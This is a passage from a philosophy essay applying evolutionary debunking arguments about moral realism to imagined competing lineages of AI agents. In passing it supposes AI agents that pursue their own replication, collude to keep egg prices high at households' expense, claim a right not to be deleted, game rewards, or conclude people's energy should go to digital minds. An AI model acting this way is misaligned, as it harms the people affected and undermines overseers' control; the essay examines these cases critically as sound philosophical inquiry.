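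Welfare is the value least exposed to an argument from competition, because agents that care for beings that cannot help them in return are usually copied less. If Welfare survives despite this disadvantage, something other than its copying rate must explain why agents hold it. The explanation might be a good argument or an error that keeps recurring. If Welfare survives because customers and regulators prefer considerate agents, its success depends on human moral opinion. The agents' belief is then no more secure than the opinions of the people who chose them, and it is less secure if those people only wanted agents that sounded kind.

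## Could competition favour agents that recognise moral truths?

The debunking argument relies on the claim that competition spreads values whether or not they are true. On the tracking account, agents that recognise moral truths leave more copies because they recognise them. Street rejected this account in favour of her adaptive link account. Naturalists can defend the tracking account by saying that moral truths are partly facts about what makes cooperation work, so agents benefit from knowing them. Other realists say that selection favours reasoning in general, and that good reasoners can then discover moral truths that bring them no advantage. Both replies concern human beings, so applying them to the three lineages extends them.

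### Moral truths as facts about cooperation

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue that once human groups became complex, people could no longer settle every question about property, work and family duties as it arose, and came to rely on shared rules. They propose that true moral principles are those that belong to a nearly optimal set of such rules. If a group adopted such a set, its members would gain a lot from cooperating and would share the gains fairly enough for almost everyone to keep cooperating. The best set depends on the group's size and way of life, but not on anyone's opinion, so a whole group can be wrong about it.

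In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two Reciprocity agents that copy each other's last move earn 3 points each per meeting while both cooperate. If one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average only 2.5 points. They can get back to 3 if one of them lets a defection pass. Where accidents are common and selfish agents are rare, "sometimes forgive" might be a moral truth in Sterelny and Fraser's sense, and agents that recognised it would earn more. The stricter rule, "always retaliate", might be true instead where selfish agents are common.

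Sterelny and Fraser describe two other ways in which moral knowledge benefits people. People do better if they can tell which partners are committed to fair dealing, and they attract such partners most reliably by being fair themselves. They can also improve the families, clubs and workplaces they belong to by following good rules and standing up to free-riders.

Sterelny and Fraser use ancient astronomy to show how a belief can spread partly because it is true. Ancient astronomy was full of errors, but people used it successfully to navigate and keep track of the seasons because it got some things right. If day length had varied with the seasons in some other way, their plans would have failed and they would have noticed. Beliefs about witches were different, because even if persecuting outsiders brought a community together, any other story about the outsiders would have worked as well.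 Sterelny and Fraser think that some moral beliefs resemble the astronomy. In their view, people came to reject cruelty partly because cruelty is wrong, and would probably have felt differently if stable cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishments. But people also adopt local rules just to fit in, including rules that prevent cooperation, such as a ban on dealings between men and women. Sterelny and Fraser therefore claim only a partial vindication of morality.

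Developers could apply the same test to Reciprocity by making accidental defections more common and seeing whether the lineage comes to think that agents should forgive more often. If it does, its moral beliefs respond to facts about cooperation. If its agents keep demanding strict retaliation while losing points, their belief doesn't respond to those facts and is more like the belief in witches.

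Artiga argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that Street was wrong to treat tracking and adaptive links as rival explanations. Crickets have fine hairs at the rear that sense moving air, and when a predator approaches, a nerve cell fires and the cricket runs. This mechanism evolved both because the cell fired often enough when there was a predator and because the cricket then ran away. Running was adaptive because the signal was often correct. Likewise, a moral belief could have spread both because of the behaviour it caused and because it was true. Artiga also rejects Street's appeal to parsimony. Street's dilemma assumes for the sake of argument that realism is true, so she cannot then object that the tracking account adds unnecessary moral truths.

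Artiga claims only to have answered the objections to tracking, not to have shown that tracking happened. The cricket example also fits some kinds of realism better than others. We can say that the nerve cell detects predators because running away benefits the cricket when there is a predator. By the same reasoning, the belief in returning help detects whatever makes returning help beneficial, such as partners who remember. Sterelny and Fraser have this kind of fact in mind, but it doesn't help a realist who thinks that moral truths are something over and above all such facts.

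### Which natural facts are the moral ones?

Street accepts that selection could have equipped people to detect many natural facts. She objects to the further claim that certain natural facts are the moral ones. A naturalist who is a realist in her sense holds that the same natural facts would be the moral ones even if everyone valued something else. To find out which facts they are, he has to start from moral judgements he already accepts, such as that Hitler was depraved, and look for the natural facts that fit them best. But selection shaped those judgements too, so the dilemma returns. If its influence had nothing to do with which natural facts are the moral ones, he could identify them only by luck. The alternative is that selection favoured people for detecting which facts are the moral ones, but Street thinks it even less clear how such esoteric knowledge could have helped anyone to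 reproduce.

Suppose a philosopher in the Reciprocity lineage identifies the good with whatever sustains fair cooperation, and one in the Replication lineage identifies it with whatever increases the number of its copies. Both philosophers are talking about natural facts, and each lineage benefits from detecting the facts it cares about. Replication agents may be excellent judges of where another copy could run. This doesn't show that their copies are good, and the success of Reciprocity agents doesn't show that cooperation is good either.

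The naturalist might answer that each lineage uses the word "good" for what it detects, so both are right. Street would reply that they are then talking past each other, and she counts a view as antirealist if it says no independent standard favours either usage. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), which discusses Timothy Williamson's criticism of this part of Street's argument, agrees with Williamson that in one sense realism about value is easy to establish, as easy as realism about other high-level properties. But self-described realists have usually wanted more than realism in that sense.

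If moral truths are facts about cooperation, Reciprocity is well supported, at least in populations where returning help keeps cooperation going. Replication is poorly supported, because a rule that everyone should promote one lineage's copies gives the other lineages little reason to cooperate. Welfare is only partly supported. Sterelny and Fraser expect most good sets of rules to include "do not be cruel", but a rule that forbade cruelty only to other cooperators, and so left out hens, could sustain cooperation just as well. It could also leave out people if AI agents no longer needed them. Sterelny and Fraser require the rules to be fair enough to keep almost everyone cooperating, but this does not protect anyone whose cooperation is not needed.

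### General reasoning and universal benevolence

A realist who thinks that hens matter may therefore prefer to base morality on reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) give the best-known argument of this kind in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They defend universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". They take this principle from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that reason could grasp basic moral principles directly. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title, explains their argument that reasoning in general clearly helps survival, so it is no mystery that people can also grasp truths that don't. For example, believing Fermat's last theorem never helped anyone have more children, but humans evolved minds that could eventually prove it. Parfit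 similarly suggests that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons.

Hull adds in *Tracking the Moral Truth* that a process can produce an ability it doesn't have itself. Natural selection can't see, but it produced animals that can. So even if selection takes no account of moral truth, the creatures it produces may still be able to recognise it.

Street argues against the idea that moral insight is a by-product of other evolved abilities. She agrees that humans didn't evolve to do astrophysics, but says that astrophysics extends more basic abilities to understand the physical world, which had obvious uses. She argues that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and that highly specialised traits, such as the human eye, don't arise as side effects of selection for something else. If moral insight instead grew out of a simpler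 ability to grasp moral truths, the realist has to explain why that simpler ability evolved.

The disagreement is therefore about whether moral insight requires anything more than general reasoning. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it does not. Their view has one advantage when applied to AI agents, since developers and customers select them for reasoning much more directly than evolution selected humans for it. An agent that can find an unjustified exemption in a contract can probably find one in its own conduct. But the agent also needs a moral premise to reason from, and philosophers disagree about which premises reason supports. Sidgwick thought it "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends on us equally, but Crisp suspects that most rational people would disagree with him.

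### Values that persist at a cost

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that evolution casts doubt on some moral principles but not others. Darwin suggested that if people had lived like bees, mothers would have thought it a duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on common-sense moral rules, but not an abstract principle such as universal benevolence. Selection can explain why people put themselves and their families first. But it would not have favoured equal concern for everyone, so belief in equal concern can't be debunked as a product of selection.

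The same could be said of a Welfare lineage that persists although its value costs it copies. Suppose that Welfare agents leave 95 copies for every 100 that the same number of other agents leave. Suppose also that in each round one in 1,000 of the other agents adopts the Welfare value, and that no agent ever gives it up. The lineage's losses and gains then balance at

share of Welfare agents = rate of adoption ÷ copying disadvantage = 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 2%.

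These newcomers count as Welfare agents, although they don't descend from the original lineage. Competition explains why the share is as low as 2% but not why it is above zero. A good argument and a recurring copying error would produce the same share if each converted one agent in 1,000 per round. To tell them apart, developers would have to look at how agents change their minds, for example whether they do so after considering an argument, and whether better reasoners do so more often.

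Even a value that reduces copying now may be a product of selection. Horn argues in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that we can't identify values free of evolutionary influence by checking whether they promote our own reproduction, because circumstances change. A taste for fat and sugar helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but it now harms many people. Selection also favours general tendencies, which can produce behaviour that doesn't help us reproduce. If most of the small children our ancestors met were relatives, a tendency to be gentle with all small children would have spread, and it could still make us gentle with the children of strangers. A Welfare lineage could have a similar history. Suppose that customers once preferred assistants that responded to signs of distress, and that these agents now work in a market where nobody pays for kindness.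 Their concern for hens means they are copied less, but it comes from a tendency that selection made common.

A value also gains no support just because selection cannot explain it. An agent that felt obliged to count blades of grass would also leave fewer copies, but nobody would infer that counting grass is a duty. Crisp points out that pure egoism, the view that each person should promote only their own good, escapes debunking as easily as universal benevolence. Selection favours partial concern for oneself and one's relatives, which differs from both. Andes (2019) goes further in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, arguing that benevolence is open to debunking too.

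*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) raises the most serious objection for Welfare. The principle that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for them. Welfare agents think that suffering is bad, and natural selection explains this belief more easily than almost any other moral belief. Some views about the good life are harder to explain in this way, such as the view that it consists of ascetic philosophical contemplation. But a Welfare agent that accepted this view could do little for animals such as hens, which cannot contemplate philosophy.

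De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that reason confirms that pain is bad, wherever that belief came from. Kahane replies that people who favour their own families can say the same about their belief. One might add that a Replication agent could also say it about its belief that its copies are good. Kahane concludes that the debunking argument against partiality either fails or also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. The same applies to AI agents that learned this belief from people. Natural selection probably explains much of Welfare's concern about pain, even if it explains none of Welfare's impartiality.

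### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Even if reasoning leads AI agents to moral truths, they may not act on them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Dung allows that such an AI might be the best moral philosopher in the world, but it would still have no reason to change its goal, because changing it would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

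The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other, and cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard for an AI to become very capable without becoming sensitive to moral considerations. Dung answers that this would show only that the AI understood morality, not that it cared about it. Most advanced systems learn partly through rewards that their developers choose, and a capable system can learn to pursue even a silly reward. Some game-playing AIs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could also teach the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

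Strong internalists about moral motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards some form of internalism, and about 45% accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed without hesitation, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not made a real moral judgement.

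Competition makes this gap between knowing and acting more important. Suppose that some agents work out that the suffering of hens matters and spend 5% of their resources on reducing it, while others reach the same conclusion and change nothing. If customers want good reasoners, both kinds benefit from their intelligence, but only the first kind gives up resources. Over many rounds, competition would favour agents that know what is right and ignore it. If strong internalism is true, those agents don't really judge that hens matter, and competition has eliminated the judgement as well as the behaviour. The argument from general reasoning might therefore explain how AI agents could have justified moral beliefs without giving any reason to expect them to treat others well.

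Hendrycks discusses morality and reason among the mechanisms that might make AIs altruistic, but warns that moral reasoning could lead AIs to conclusions that are bad for people. For instance, a Welfare agent might decide that the computing power and energy people use would produce more well-being if they went to digital minds. A realist would have to count this as a success for moral reasoning if the agent were right, but people would need some way of finding the mistake if it were wrong.

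### Checking moral reasoning from outside

Mathematicians can find mistakes with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on why anyone believes the theorem. If AI agents wrote out their moral arguments just as precisely, a proof checker could check those too.

A Welfare agent might argue that everyone's good counts equally, that suffering is bad for a hen, and that the hen's suffering therefore counts as much as equal suffering in anyone else. A Replication agent might argue that each new copy of itself is good, that one ought to bring about what is good, and that it therefore ought to copy itself. The proof checker would accept both arguments, because both conclusions follow from their premises. It would also accept a valid mathematical proof wherever the axioms came from. But much of mathematics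 is also tested in practice, because engineers use it to build bridges, and repeated collapses would be evidence of a mistake.

Some moral premises can be tested in this way. Scientists can investigate whether hens feel pain, and developers can measure whether a rule about returning help increases cooperation. On Sterelny and Fraser's view, measurements of cooperation are direct evidence of moral truth. Someone who doubts that morality is about cooperation will question whether cooperation is the right thing to measure, and no experiment can settle that.

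A record of recognising thousands of mathematical truths is good evidence that an agent reasons well, and a defender of general reasoning could argue that we should perhaps also trust the agent when it finds a moral principle self-evident. But a Welfare agent and a Replication agent could have equally good records and find opposite principles self-evident. Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they disagree with people who are as competent as they are. On this view, a single brilliant AI agent could not settle whether a moral principle is true unless equally brilliant agents agreed with it.

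### Convergence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim a kind of agreement on universal benevolence among leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp doubts this because those traditions mostly tie benevolence to social roles or reciprocity, which falls well short of complete impartiality. An egoist could also cite these traditions, since many hold that some self-love is reasonable or even required.

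If separate AI lineages all profit from returning help, their agreement on Reciprocity is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose we start out thinking that Reciprocity is as likely to be true as false. Where returning help pays, a lineage has a 95% chance of coming to believe in it if it is true and a 94% chance if it is false, because the payoffs do nearly all the work. If 20 separate lineages come to believe in it, the odds that it is true rise only to

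(0.95 ÷ 0.94)^20 ≈ 1.2 to 1.

Now suppose that ten other lineages live where returning help costs them copies. Each has a 20% chance of accepting Reciprocity if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If three accept it and seven do not, then on this evidence alone the odds are

(0.2 ÷ 0.1)^3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9)^7 ≈ 3.5 to 1.

Three lineages that accept a value that puts them at a disadvantage can thus be better evidence than 20 that benefit from it, even when most of the three's neighbours reject it. But these invented figures are based on the assumption that agents have at least some ability to recognise moral truths. A debunker would deny this and say that a lineage is equally likely to accept Reciprocity whether or not it is true, in which case no amount of agreement changes the odds that it is true. Developers would also have to count lineages that had died out, since those that accept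 a disadvantageous value are the least likely to survive.

The two kinds of realist would interpret such an experiment differently. Sterelny and Fraser say the best rules depend on a group's circumstances, so lineages that recognise moral truths should agree when they face the same problems but may disagree when they face different ones. On their view, beliefs that follow the incentives for cooperation could be a sign of moral knowledge. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that universal benevolence is true everywhere, so if agents accepted it only where doing so benefited them, that would suggest they had not recognised its truth.

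Either way, the lineages would have to be independent, and AI agents that learned from the same human writing are not. Developers could try training some agents on text without any moral discussion, but people praise, blame and make excuses in almost everything they write. An agent that had never read any praise, blame or excuses might not understand the question of whether one should return help.

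## Does the goodness of survival or cooperation justify the values that were selected?

Realists can accept that selection never favoured anyone for recognising moral truths and still deny that people have true moral beliefs only by luck. Two things can go together because a third thing explains both. In an example from Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, leaves change colour as the weather gets colder, but the cold doesn't cause the change. The Earth's tilt lowers the temperature and also reduces the sunlight, and the loss of sunlight makes the leaves change. Realists who give third-factor replies look for something similar in ethics that would explain both why selection favoured a belief and why the belief tends to be true.

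Ip (2020), in *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, describes a stranger pill than Joyce's, adapted from Erik Wielenberg. It makes a man called Mario believe that France won the 2018 World Cup, and by backward causation it also makes France win. The victory did not cause Mario's belief, but learning about the pill gives him no reason to doubt his belief, because the pill ensures that the belief and the result agree.

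Nobody thinks that evolution shaped the moral truths, so a third factor must be linked to them in some other way. Ip distinguishes two kinds of link. On some versions, the third factor makes certain moral claims true, as having a certain kind of mind might give someone rights. On Enoch's version, the third factor is that something is good, and many other moral truths fit with its being good. Either way, the realist must also show that moral beliefs match the truth closely enough to remain justified.

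### Enoch: survival is somewhat good

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the hardest task for realists is to explain why people's beliefs about what they ought to do match the independent truths about it. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, quotes a later statement of the problem, which says that the judgements people accept about what they ought to do are very often true and the ones they reject are very often false. A realist like Enoch can't explain this by saying that the judgements make the truths true, or that the truths cause the judgements. Lutz also quotes Hartry Field, who compared a similar puzzle about mathematics to someone having nearly all true beliefs about a remote village in Nepal with no connection to it. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, is tempted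 by this kind of realism but considers the unexplained match by far the most pressing epistemic objection to it.

Enoch's explanation has three steps:

- Natural selection "aims" at survival and reproduction, and it shaped people's moral beliefs accordingly.
- Survival is at least somewhat good.
- Selection therefore pushed people towards beliefs that guide them to something good, and such beliefs tend to be true.

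For example, people who believe that pain is bad avoid injuries and live longer. If survival is good, this belief leads them towards something good. (Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, gives a related defence that starts from pleasure.)

Selection "aims" at survival only in the metaphorical sense that it favours traits because they aid survival. As Mogensen explains, when biologists say that black-headed gulls remove empty eggshells from their nests in order to protect their chicks from predators, they mean only that selection favoured the habit because it had this effect.

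Enoch's argument requires just that survival is usually better than death for creatures like us, even if only because it makes other goods possible. Survival doesn't have to be the highest good, or good in every case. The survival of some especially evil creature, for example, might be bad. Enoch also has to explain only a modest match between people's moral beliefs and the moral truth, since no realist thinks that human intuitions are infallible. Schechter suggests comparing the moral view people actually hold with one picked at random from all the coherent ones. Realists then need to explain only why the actual view is much closer to the truth than the random one is likely to be.

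Enoch expects reasoning to improve on this start, as people remove inconsistencies and draw analogies. Suppose a person settles moral questions by following the majority of nine independent considerations. If each has a 60% chance of pointing the right way, the majority is right 73% of the time. With a 40% chance each, that falls to 27%, and at 50% the majority does no better than a single consideration. A small difference in the starting point can therefore make a large difference to the result. In Street's analogy of a boat adrift, Enoch thinks that the wind happens to blow roughly towards Bermuda, and that a sailor who also reasons about his course can get closer still.

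### How much luck is left?

On Enoch's view, moral truths cause nothing, so the goodness of survival can't be why selection favours it. It is a coincidence that selection favours something good. Enoch accepts that some coincidence remains, but thinks he has reduced many coincidences, between moral beliefs and the corresponding truths, to a single one. He also doubts that selection could have "aimed" at anything other than survival and reproduction, and suspects that similar luck lies behind other evolved abilities, such as mathematical reasoning.

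Reducing thousands of lucky facts to one is progress, because one is easier to accept. It helps less to doubt that what selection favours and what is good could have failed to match. Perhaps selection had to favour survival and survival had to be good, but it might still seem lucky that two unrelated necessities agree.

In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, a review of Enoch's book, Lenman (2014) calls the whole story "starkly incredible". He describes planning a long drive on Christmas Day, when only petrol stations will be open and their food is not very nice, and concludes that he should make chicken sandwiches. Lenman thinks he can make sense of this with only his own desires and some intelligence in ordering them, without any match between evolution and a realm of independent truths. He also objects that people who evolved to survive would find it hard to deny that survival is good, so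 Enoch begs the question by appealing to the plausibility of that claim. But he allows that we would have to believe Enoch's account if there were compelling grounds for robust realism and the account were the best available to it. His incredulity therefore counts more against realism as a whole than against Enoch's defence of it.

Ip asks how closely other moral truths have to fit with the goodness of survival. If they only have to be consistent with it, the reply supports almost anything, since "torture is good" doesn't contradict "survival is good". If a moral claim and "survival is good" must support each other, the belief that pain is bad passes, but so does the belief that one should help relatives and never strangers. Ip thinks the belief that it is right to kill people who cannot contribute to society also passes, because it might have helped the species survive. Enoch could answer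 that a modest correlation leaves room for such errors. But the correlation doesn't show which beliefs are errors, so it supports human morality in general much better than any particular part of it.

The philosopher Jeff Behrends (2013) criticises Enoch's reply and offers a bolder one with a similar structure. Enoch tries to show that a match between moral beliefs and moral truths wouldn't be too surprising, while Behrends argues that if realism is correct, it would be remarkable if there were no significant match. Lutz counts Behrends's argument among the attempts to explain the match without assuming what the sceptic questions.

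One way to reach such a strong conclusion is to treat survival as a means. People have to be alive to relieve suffering, keep promises or make art, so they have a reason to survive under nearly every moral view, and nobody has to decide first which view is correct. But the survival of a person who spends his life being cruel does no good, even though he too would have to be alive to do good. Survival is useful only to those who use it well, so its usefulness cannot show that they have the right values.

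Lutz doubts that explaining the match between moral beliefs and moral facts is enough. He thinks the demand for an explanation concerns what the world is like, and that the more serious problem is that knowledge requires a suitable link between belief and fact, which non-natural moral facts can't provide. Schechter replies to arguments of this sort that moral beliefs could still be true and justified even if they didn't strictly count as knowledge. That would be enough to answer a debunking argument, which concerns justification.

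### What does selection among AI agents "aim" at?

All these philosophers were thinking of people. Their replies extend to AI agents only if copying some agents more than others also promotes something good. If a value spreads because its holders get copied, then in Mogensen's sense it exists "in order to" get them copied. The good might then be the survival of each agent, the persistence of its lineage or a larger number of copies.

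The survival of each agent is the closest counterpart to what Enoch had in mind, but copying doesn't always promote it. Suppose each agent in one lineage runs for a year and then leaves two copies, while each agent in another runs for a day, leaves two copies and shuts down. After ten days the second lineage has 1,024 agents for every one it started with, and none of its original agents is still running. Selection here favours the shorter-lived agents. Pacific salmon also die soon after they spawn. But human parents usually had to stay alive for years to raise children, so in our ancestors survival and reproduction mostly went together.

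An AI agent's survival is also less clearly good than a person's. Death deprives a person of future experiences and the chance to finish their plans. If an AI agent has no experiences, and a copy with all its memories completes its plans, shutting it down may deprive it of nothing. An agent that does have experiences might lose a great deal, or might be better off shut down if its experiences are mostly bad.

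The persistence of a lineage fits differential copying better, since a lineage lasts as long as its members keep leaving copies. But persistence seems good only if the members have good lives or do something worthwhile. A lineage can also persist while its values change completely. If a Reciprocity lineage lasts for a thousand rounds but ends up with only selfish agents, its persistence does not count in favour of returning help.

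Selection most directly rewards having more copies than other lineages. Suppose there is enough computing power for 10,000 agents. When Reciprocity grows from 100 agents to 9,900, the other lineages shrink from 9,900 to 100. If each agent's existence is equally good, the total amount of good stays the same. Competition can increase the total, for example when profitable agents pay for new data centres, but a lineage can also grow purely at the expense of others.

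The success of many copies does not by itself show that copying is good. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which argues from evolution against building general AI, answers the objection that evolution shows what has happened, not what should happen, by saying that evolutionary evidence can inform ethical conclusions without determining them. Enoch's argument stays within this limit, because he takes the goodness of survival as a separate premise instead of inferring it from the fact that selection favours survival. Most people already accept that premise. Few accept that more copies of an AI agent are good, so a defender of copying would first have to argue for it.

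While people choose which agents to copy, Enoch's reply works better if it appeals to the goodness of helping people rather than the goodness of survival. Developers keep the agents that customers find helpful. Helping people is at least somewhat good, so the values that spread should be roughly right, whether or not an agent's own survival matters. This may be the most plausible version of the reply for AI agents, but it covers only what customers reward. Many customers care more about the price of eggs than about the welfare of hens, and customers may reward flattery as well as help.

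### Survival and the three lineages

Suppose first that the survival of individual agents is good. Reciprocity is then fairly well justified, because agents that return help keep one another running. Their belief that they should return help is true at least to the extent that returning help has this effect. But the reply would equally support a rule of helping only members of one's own lineage wherever that rule kept its followers running, which is Ip's objection about relatives and strangers again.

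The reply does little to support Replication, since a new copy may take computing power from an agent that is already running. Suppose instead that it is good for there to be more agents, perhaps because they enjoy their existence. Agents from another lineage would be just as good if they enjoyed theirs as much, so this gives Replication agents no reason to prefer copies of themselves. Using the reply to support their belief would require assuming that their own copies are good in themselves, which is the belief in question.

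For Welfare, the reply can backfire. It makes selection a weak guide to moral truth, so the fact that selection usually works against Welfare becomes evidence that Welfare is false. Suppose a realist initially gives Welfare a 50% chance of being true and thinks that selection makes 60% of true values common but only 40% of false ones. Learning that selection makes Welfare rare should lower the realist's confidence in it to 40%.

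Welfare agents can avoid this result by using Enoch's premise without the rest of his argument. If survival is good for creatures like us, it may also be good for a hen, whether or not anyone profits from keeping her alive. This gives some support to caring about hens, but the support comes from the claim that survival is good, not from how Welfare spread. Survival is also a poor substitute for well-being, since a hen can survive a long time in a cage while suffering every day.

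### Brosnan: cooperation promotes well-being

The philosopher Kevin Brosnan (2011) uses cooperation to link natural selection to moral truth. Cooperation tends to promote well-being, and what promotes well-being is good. Selection favoured people who believed that cooperating was good, because they cooperated more and benefited from it. The benefits that spread the belief also make it likely to be true.

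This seems tailor-made for Reciprocity, whose agents prosper by returning help. But the well-being that cooperation promotes may belong only to those who cooperate, and others may pay for it. Suppose two Reciprocity agents run rival egg shops in a town of 100 households. A box of eggs costs a shop $2. If either shop charges $3.50, every household buys a box each week from the cheapest shop, or half buy from each if the prices are equal. If both charge $4, only 80 households buy. The weekly profits are these:

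| | Rival charges $4.00 | Rival charges $3.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A shop charging $4.00 earns | $80 | $0 |
| A shop charging $3.50 earns | $150 | $75 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which charging $4 counts as cooperating. If the agents expect to compete for many more weeks, each can keep its price at $4 as long as the other does. Together the shops then earn $10 more a week than if both charged $3.50. The 80 households that still buy eggs pay $40 more in total, and the other 20 go without. Each agent sincerely believes that it ought to return a favour, and this belief makes the town worse off.

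Brosnan could reply that cooperation is good only when it promotes well-being overall, and that it usually does. But competition wouldn't lead the agents to make an exception when it doesn't. An agent that charged $3.50 out of concern for the households would earn $75 a week once its rival matched that price. Shops elsewhere whose agents kept to $4 would earn $80, and if profits pay for copies, their agents would spread. Selection therefore favours a broader belief than Brosnan's premises support, since they support returning help only when this doesn't harm others more than it benefits the partners.

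Outsiders matter even more if AI agents have no well-being of their own, because everyone whose well-being counts is then an outsider to the agents' cooperation, including the shops' owners. If two agents help each other deliver medicine on time, they do good because patients recover, and any benefit to the agents adds nothing. Their profits and number of copies therefore wouldn't show whether their cooperation was good.

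Brosnan's version supports Welfare, but it assumes that what promotes well-being is good, which is close to the Welfare value itself. An agent entitled to assume that would hardly need an argument from selection. Brosnan's version doesn't support Replication, since more copies need not mean more well-being.

David Copp, who also defends a third-factor reply, connects cooperation and truth more closely. As Ip explains Copp's view, a moral claim is true if it follows from the code that members of a society would rationally choose to meet their needs and serve their values. On this view, selection favoured societies with such codes because the codes kept the peace, so the beliefs that selection encouraged tend to be true. Ip objects that societies with different values would choose different codes, so moral truth would depend on people's attitudes and Copp would have given up realism. The egg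 shops raise a further problem, because if the agents formed a society of their own, they might rationally choose a code that required them to keep prices high. The households would have a say only if they counted as members.

### Wielenberg: minds that have rights

Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental abilities, so his account doesn't assume that survival or cooperation is good. To believe that one has a right not to be killed, one must be able to reason and to understand what death and the future are. Wielenberg thinks that anyone with these abilities has the right, so anyone who believes they have it is correct. Evolution explains why we have the abilities, because reasoning and language helped our ancestors survive. Ip notes that Wielenberg tries to explain only some moral beliefs, such as beliefs about rights.

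Moral Apologetics grants that this account is consistent but asks why abilities that, like opposable thumbs, evolved as aids to survival should give anyone a special moral status. Ip similarly objects that Wielenberg has to accept the link between abilities and rights as a brute fact. Moral Apologetics also considers it astonishing luck that a universe without purposes produced beings with rights. This last worry seems less serious for the debunking debate, because if no such beings had evolved, nobody would have held any beliefs about rights, true or false.

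If Wielenberg is right about people, an AI agent that understands what it would lose by being deleted may also have a right not to be deleted. An agent that claims this right only because its training text contained many similar claims need not have it, since it may lack the abilities the right depends on. Developers could find it hard to tell the two apart, especially if customers prefer agents that talk as if they had rights.

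The rights version changes which lineages benefit. Under it, Reciprocity agents have no duty to return a favour, but they may not delete a partner that has the relevant abilities, even after the partner stops being useful. Replication agents have no reason to make copies, because a right not to be killed does not include a right to be created. They may even have a reason not to make copies, since each copy could have rights that limit what anyone may do with it.

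The argument supports only some of a Welfare agent's beliefs. It doesn't support the belief that hens matter, because hens can't reason about death or the future. Ip allows that some animals may have a right to life on other grounds, but Wielenberg's third factor doesn't establish one. People do have the relevant abilities, and would keep them even if AI agents no longer needed anyone's help. A Welfare agent that believes people have a right not to be killed would therefore remain correct on Wielenberg's view. Competition could still make that belief rare, as it could any concern that uses an agent's resources to help those who can't help in return.

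## Does the goodness of pleasure justify the values that were selected?

A hen has no right to life on Wielenberg's account, but she can still feel pain. Skarsaune defends realism by starting from pleasure and pain. His argument resembles Enoch's, with pleasure in place of survival, except that he doesn't need to assume pleasure is good, because he argues that Street's dilemma doesn't harm realists either way.

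### An argument by cases

The argument concerns a claim that Skarsaune calls P: pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. If a massage would give Anna pleasure, P implies that she has a reason to get one, but not that anyone else has a reason to give her one. "Usually" allows for rare exceptions, perhaps including the pleasure a sadist takes in cruelty.

Ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex, social status and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants, so the tendency to enjoy them spread. What people enjoyed also influenced what they judged to be good. If pleasure is good for whoever feels it, then selection made eating good for people by making it pleasant, and so the process that led them to believe that eating is good also made that belief true.

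Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony" account. If P is true, pleasure is good independently of selection, which only determined what people enjoy. If they had evolved to enjoy chewing bark, they would have valued it, and it would have been good for them. The account doesn't require anyone to detect a moral truth, so it differs from the tracking account, which Street thought was the only explanation available to realists on the relation horn.

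The harmony covers only beliefs that people hold because of pleasure and pain. Skarsaune finds three other evolved tendencies in Street's article: to return good for good and ill for ill, to admire altruists, and to treat outsiders worse than insiders. He thinks these influence people less. Christian ethics rejects repaying like with like, Nietzsche rejected admiring altruists, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouritism towards insiders. By contrast, people can hardly help thinking that starving or breaking a leg is bad. So if P is true, selection influenced people most where it also pushed them towards the truth.

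Skarsaune admits that this last step is less conclusive, because it depends on how far selection's influence extends and how much error a realist can accept. The step also gives little support to the value of the Reciprocity lineage, even among people, because returning help is one of the tendencies he leaves undefended, except where people enjoy it.

Now suppose that P is false. Then people are wrong to think that they have more reason to eat food they like than food they dislike, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. If pain isn't bad even for the person in pain, it is hard to see how it could give anyone else a reason to act, so people are also wrong to think that a friend's headache is a reason to offer an aspirin. Many of people's beliefs about value are like these. Street objects that realists on the no-relation horn have to accept that many or most of our beliefs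 about value are probably false. Skarsaune replies that this is no objection to realism, because if P is false, many or most of those beliefs are in fact false.

### The pain dilemma

Street anticipates an appeal to pain and argues that it fails because the badness of pain depends on attitudes. She considers a definition on which a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it as a reason to do whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. The sensation counts as a pain because of this reaction. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them, so by this definition they are no longer in pain.

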